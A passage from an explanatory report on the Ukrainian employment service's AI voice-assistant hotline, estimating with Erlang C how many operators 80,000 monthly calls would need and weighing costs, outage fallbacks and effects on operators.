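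The strategy has five parts. The service is to seek out people who need work but don't come to it, help employers plan their hiring, base training on shortages in the economy, give each job seeker individual support, and improve its data and digital systems, partly through Obrii. Dengi.ua's *Служба зайнятості оновить підходи у роботі з бізнесом та людьми* (2026) lists a single system of case management and digital individual plans among the changes. The action plan runs to 2028, but the ministry wants the main changes in place by the end of 2027.

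Individual support would change why people call. A caller with an individual plan may want to postpone a course or explain why a job was unsuitable. Such calls take longer than a question about documents and require the case file, so the hotline could get more calls under the strategy while the assistant completes a smaller share of them.

Daria Marchak, a deputy economy minister, said the service's main measure of success should be the number of people who find work, according to a second Dengi.ua article. A hotline that handled 80,000 calls but helped few people into jobs would do badly by that standard.

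Dengi.ua's two reports on the strategy do not mention the hotline or the 80,000 calls, so the ministry's call target still has no public deadline. However, the strategy's timetable suggests that much of the growth should come by the end of 2027 if the reform goes to plan.

### How many operators 80,000 calls need

Contact centres usually estimate staffing with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It gives the chance that a caller has to wait because every operator is busy. The calculation starts with the load, A, which is the average number of calls in progress at once:

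A = λ × h

Here λ is the number of calls per hour and h is the average length of a call in hours. With N operators on the line, the chance P that a caller has to wait is:

P = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + W)

where W = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The share of callers who get an answer within a target time t is then:

S = 1 − P × e^(−(N − A) × t/h)

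where e is about 2.718 and t and h are in the same unit.

Suppose the contact centre is open for 198 hours a month (22 days of nine hours), calls last four minutes, and it aims to answer 80% within 20 seconds. If all 4,000 calls came during those hours, there would be 20.2 an hour, and the load would be 20.2 × 4/60 = 1.35. With three operators, P is about 0.185 and 84% of callers get through within 20 seconds. With two, only 49% do. The centre therefore needs three operators on the line at once.

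The same steps give the number of operators for larger volumes and longer calls:

| Calls reaching operators each month | Average call | Load (A) | Operators needed | Answered within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 min | 1.3 | 3 | 84% |
| 80,000 | 4 min | 26.9 | 32 | 83% |
| 60,000 (assistant takes a quarter) | 4 min | 20.2 | 25 | 85% |
| 60,000 | 4 min 40 s | 23.6 | 29 | 86% |
| 60,000 | 5 min | 25.3 | 30 | 80% |
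| 60,000 | 5 min 20 s | 26.9 | 32 | 81% |

Handling twenty times as many calls takes only about eleven times as many operators, because in a large team somebody usually finishes a call soon. In a small team, two calls at once can occupy most of the staff.

If the assistant takes a quarter of the calls and the rest still average four minutes, it saves seven operators. But the calls it finishes are likely to be the short ones. If they would have taken an operator two minutes each, the remaining calls average four minutes and 40 seconds, and the saving falls to three operators. If the remaining calls average five minutes and 20 seconds, there is no saving, because 60,000 calls of that length take as much time as 80,000 four-minute calls.

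These figures are for people on the line at one time, so the total number of employees must be higher. An operator with a full-time contract might spend 120 hours a month taking calls, after holidays, sickness, breaks and training. On that assumption, 32 places on the line require 53 employees (32 × 198 / 120), 25 places require 42, and today's three require five.

ElevenLabs writes that 80,000 calls are "far more than can be covered with new hires alone". That seems exaggerated for short information calls, since a national service could probably hire about 50 more employees. The claim is more plausible if the remote service centre handles applications by phone. With eight-minute calls, the load would be almost 54, so the centre would need more than 54 operators on the line just to keep the queue from growing. Hiring may also be hard. In a 2025 survey by the service and the aid organisation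 Helvetas, 38.5% of Ukrainian businesses had trouble finding staff.

The seven-operator saving also assumes that the assistant takes a quarter of the calls made during working hours. In the pilot it took about a quarter of all calls but probably only 6% of those in working hours. If a fifth of the 80,000 calls came at night or at weekends, 64,000 would come while the centre was open. If the assistant still took only 6% of those, the centre would need 25 operator places instead of 26, a daytime saving of one operator. Saving more would require the assistant to take many more daytime calls.

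The formula assumes a steady average rate of calls and callers who never hang up while waiting. Real lines are busier in the morning, so the centre would need more staff then and fewer in the afternoon. Managers should run the calculation separately for each half-hour, using their own call records.

### What the assistant would cost

Neither the ministry's announcement nor ElevenLabs' case study gives a price or describes a contract. Ukrainian public bodies normally publish their purchases on Prozorro, the state procurement site, so a journalist could look for a contract there. If a donor paid for the pilot, or ElevenLabs provided it free, Prozorro may have no record of it. A free pilot also wouldn't show what the employment service would pay for 80,000 calls a month.

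Suppose the assistant costs 10 US cents a minute, including the language model and the phone connection, and an operator earns 25,000 hryvnia a month before tax. The employer's social contribution of 22% brings the operator's monthly cost to 30,500 hryvnia, or about 680 dollars at the July 2026 exchange rate. In a team of 32, operators would be talking for 84% of their time on the line. A minute of conversation with an operator would then cost about 5 hryvnia, or 11 cents, almost the same as with the assistant.

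If the assistant took 20,000 four-minute calls a month, it would cost 8,000 dollars. It would save the pay of 11 operators, about 7,500 dollars, provided the remaining calls didn't get longer. If it answered all 80,000 calls first and spent a minute on each of the 60,000 it passed to operators, the cost would rise by 6,000 dollars. In a country with low wages, an agency can't assume that a voice assistant is cheaper than operators during the day.

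The comparison is very different outside working hours. Keeping one operator on the line for all of those hours would take five employees and cost about 3,400 dollars a month. The assistant could answer the roughly 800 calls that now come in during that time for 320 dollars. This is a strong argument for using it then, even if it never reduces daytime staff, although a recorded message with a callback the next morning might be cheaper still.

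Someone also has to maintain the texts. After changes in the law in 2025, the State Tax Service rewrote 1,499 of the questions and answers in its knowledge base and limited the validity of another 993. At half an hour each, the rewriting alone would take about 750 hours, or half of one employee's year. Much of this work doesn't grow with the number of calls, so it adds more to the cost of each call on a line with 4,000 calls a month than on one with 80,000. Operators and the website need correct texts too, so the service shouldn't count all of this work as a cost of the assistant.

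### Busy hours and breakdowns

The number of calls the assistant can handle at once depends on the contract and the phone connection. At 80,000 calls a month, about 27 calls would be in progress at any time on an ordinary day. The assistant would handle about seven of them if it took a quarter of calls, but all 27 when an air raid alert began. Because calls arrive irregularly, the contract should allow about 38 simultaneous calls to keep busy signals below 1% during an alert.

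Obrii could cause much larger peaks. If it sent a message to 100,000 people and 3% of them rang within the hour, the hotline would get 3,000 calls, with about 200 in progress at any time. Spreading the messages over ten working days would reduce this to about 33 extra calls an hour. The people who schedule Obrii's messages need to agree on the timing with those who run the phone line before each campaign.

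Every part of the system also needs a fallback:

| What fails | What happens | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Power in the operators' building | Operators can't take calls | The assistant answers until a generator or batteries restore power |
| A telephone network | Its customers can't reach the hotline | A second number on another network, published in advance |
| The internet link to the assistant | The assistant can't answer | A second link by a different route; until it works, calls go to operators |
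| ElevenLabs or the language model's supplier | The assistant goes silent or can't reply | Operators by day; a recorded message and a callback list at night |

The first fallback fails if the telephone switchboard is in the operators' building and has no backup power, because a power cut there also cuts off the assistant. The second could follow the model of the State Tax Service, which has a free number and a separate number for each of Ukraine's three large mobile networks. A cyberattack in December 2023 disrupted the largest network, Kyivstar, for days.

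The fewer operators the service employs, the harder it is to handle calls when the assistant fails during the day. Suppose the assistant takes a quarter of the 80,000 monthly calls, so the service employs only enough operators to fill 25 places. If the assistant fails at 11:00, those operators can finish at most 375 four-minute calls an hour, while 404 come in. The queue grows by 29 calls an hour until callers start hanging up. The service could keep a few employees in other jobs trained to answer phones for an afternoon.

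### What changes for the operators

If the assistant answers questions about documents and opening hours, operators will spend their day on harder calls about missing payments and disputed decisions, and on callers the assistant has already failed to help. They will have fewer easy calls, which give them a short rest and give new operators a chance to learn. Managers could route some routine calls to new operators, which would reduce the assistant's share but train the staff the remote service centre needs.

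The growth in calls will make the work more intense even without the assistant. Three operators handling 4,000 calls a month are each on a call about 45% of the time, compared with 84% for 32 operators handling 80,000 calls. A larger team is more efficient because its members wait less between calls, but operators also use that time to write notes or recover from a difficult conversation.

Some experienced operators will have to check the assistant's answers, correct its texts and decide when it should transfer a call. This skilled work needs scheduled hours and a share of the staffing budget. If managers expect operators to do it between calls, it will probably stop when the line gets busy.

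Job losses at the hotline seem unlikely in the short run. At 4,000 calls a month, the centre still needs three operators if the assistant takes a quarter of the calls, because two would answer only 69% of the rest within 20 seconds. At 80,000 calls, it would need ten operators even if the assistant took three quarters of them. Компьютерное Обозрение reports that the ministry aims to handle more calls without a proportional increase in operators, which suggests fewer new jobs more than it suggests dismissals. The risk is greater for people who answer phones at regional centres if the service moves their calls to the national line. It is also greater for everyone if call volume doesn't grow as expected while the assistant's share keeps rising.

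The best-known study of AI in customer support supports giving operators AI help as well. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examined 5,172 agents who answered customers by text chat at a company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI tool that followed the conversation and suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. Agents got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

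Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30%, while the best and most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. With the tool, agents with two months' experience performed as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

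The tool assisted workers rather than replacing them, so the study is not evidence that an assistant answering alone would do as well. The conversations were also in writing. Text agents have time to read a suggestion and can handle several chats at once, while a phone operator has to read while the caller is talking.

If the average gain did carry over to the phone, each operator would be 15% faster. A four-minute call would take about three and a half minutes, and 80,000 calls would need 28 operators instead of 32. The service would need 29 if the assistant instead took a quarter of the calls and left the longer ones to operators. An operator with such a tool could also open the case file and correct a bad suggestion before the caller heard it. The assistant already gives operators some help by summarizing transferred calls, and the service could test a fuller tool with newly hired operators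 first.

### The expansion since July

Neither party has published anything since July to suggest that traffic is approaching 80,000 calls a month, but work on Obrii has continued. In September the ministry and Google were preparing to let people find a job and sign an employment contract through Diia, according to Мінфін's *Знайти роботу й підписати трудовий договір через «Дію»* (2026). As more people use these services, the hotline should get more questions about them, whether or not Obrii starts contacting people first.

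Tsybort sees "strong potential" for using the assistant in other state services, but the ministry has not named any. ElevenLabs' voice for Diia.AI and its tutors for Mriia, an education app, don't handle phone calls, so they aren't extensions of the hotline pilot.

The State Tax Service's line would be an obvious candidate for a voice assistant because of its call volume, although nobody has announced such a plan. Its callers ask most often about income tax, social contributions, the single tax, cash registers, VAT and the status of electronic reports. An assistant without access to personal records could explain the general rules on the first five, but couldn't tell a company whether the tax service had accepted its report.
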